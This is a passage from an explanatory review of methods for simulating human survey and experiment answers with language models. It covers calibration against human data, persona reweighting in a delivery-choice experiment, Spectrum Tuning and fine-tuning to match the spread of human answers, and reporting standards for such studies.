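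Researchers can partly test surrogacy with past experiments. In human data not used for calibration, the average corrected answer should equal the average human answer in each condition. The linear calibration failed a version of this test on the headlines, while the other two calibrations passed. But a calibration can pass on old treatments and fail on a new one. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, a new treatment worked partly in a way that the model's answers did not reflect. The calibrated estimate missed 0.14 of a true effect of 0.72, and the researcher would not have known without human answers to the new treatment.

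An experiment on delivery options in online shopping shows that a correction may carry over in one direction but not another. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers with many personas and learned a weight for each persona so that the totals matched real regional choice shares. In the full human experiment, a new feature lowered the share of same-day deliveries by 0.60 percentage points. With weights learned from a tenth of the regions, the simulation estimated a drop of 0.65 points in the others.

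Extrapolating over time was less successful. With human data from only the first day, the simulation estimated a drop of 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.26. The human data from that day alone gave a drop of 0.17 points, with an interval from a drop of 0.43 to a rise of 0.09. The full experiment found a drop of 0.60 points. The simulation's estimate was slightly closer to that result, and its narrow interval made it look far more precise, but the interval fell well short of 0.60. Reweighting personas also requires their choices to vary, because no set of weights can change the total if every persona chooses the same option.

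### Retraining for variety

Researchers who can change a model's weights can train it to match the distribution of people's answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) does this with more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable answers, including opinion surveys and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then gives several answers in random order. Training rewards the model for the probability it assigns to these answers, so the model does best by learning how they vary.

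The researchers compared three versions of each model on tasks from sources that the training had not used. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences from human answers to international opinion questions, where lower is better:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

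Most of the benefit comes from avoiding ordinary instruction tuning. Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Its practical advantage is that the tuned models follow the answer format more reliably, putting more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for base models.

Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, Spectrum Tuning gave Gemma much better probabilities but only slightly more accurate predictions about individuals. When Gemma predicted a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's other answers, its hit rate was 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning and 40.4% after instruction tuning. Its average logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.36 rather than 4.10, because the Spectrum-tuned model was far less confident when it was wrong.

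The main drawback is that the retrained models generally did worse on standard tests than ordinary instruction-tuned models, and about as well as base models. The method also has to start from a base model, so it can't be used on closed models.

Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers can also bring the spread of a model's answers close to the human spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. It measured the probability that two answers to the same question, from the same demographic group, are identical. Before training, this probability was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human figure for three of the models. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, each one person's answer to one question, the typical ratio to the human figure was between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model and survey.

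Training on too little data can move a model further from the human spread. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to that spread, but early in training its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before recovering. The clearest cases of too much variety came from computer programs rather than surveys. Two of the four models wrote programs that differed more from one another than human solutions did, while the other two showed less variety than humans. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

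A model can match the spread of people's choices and still favour a different option. If 70% of people choose the target, a model that chooses it 30% of the time gets a perfect score on this measure. Retraining should also bring the choice shares closer to people's, but researchers have to check that separately.

### What a study should report

A study that estimates levels should report the human and model choice shares for every item and condition, before and after any correction. It should state how many people and items the researchers used to fit the correction, including any whose data influenced the prompt or, as in the product surveys, the reference statements. It should then test the correction on people and items outside that set.

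For treatment effects, readers need the uncorrected simulated effect, the corrected effect, and the effect estimated from the same human data without the model, all with confidence intervals. The effective sample size then shows how many human participants would be needed to match the corrected estimate's precision without the model. If nobody has yet received the treatment, researchers should state which assumptions link the simulated effect to the effect in people and how well the correction performed on earlier treatments.

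When measuring the spread of responses, the study should separate differences between personas from differences between repeated calls with the same persona, and compare both with human data where possible. A total spread similar to that of humans can come entirely from the sampling temperature or from the way text is converted into ratings.

Hullman and colleagues also want researchers to disclose how they used simulations to choose a study and what the human results were. A researcher who simulates responses to 40 messages and tests the best three on people should report all 40 simulated effects. Over many studies, these records would show how often simulated rankings pick treatments that work.
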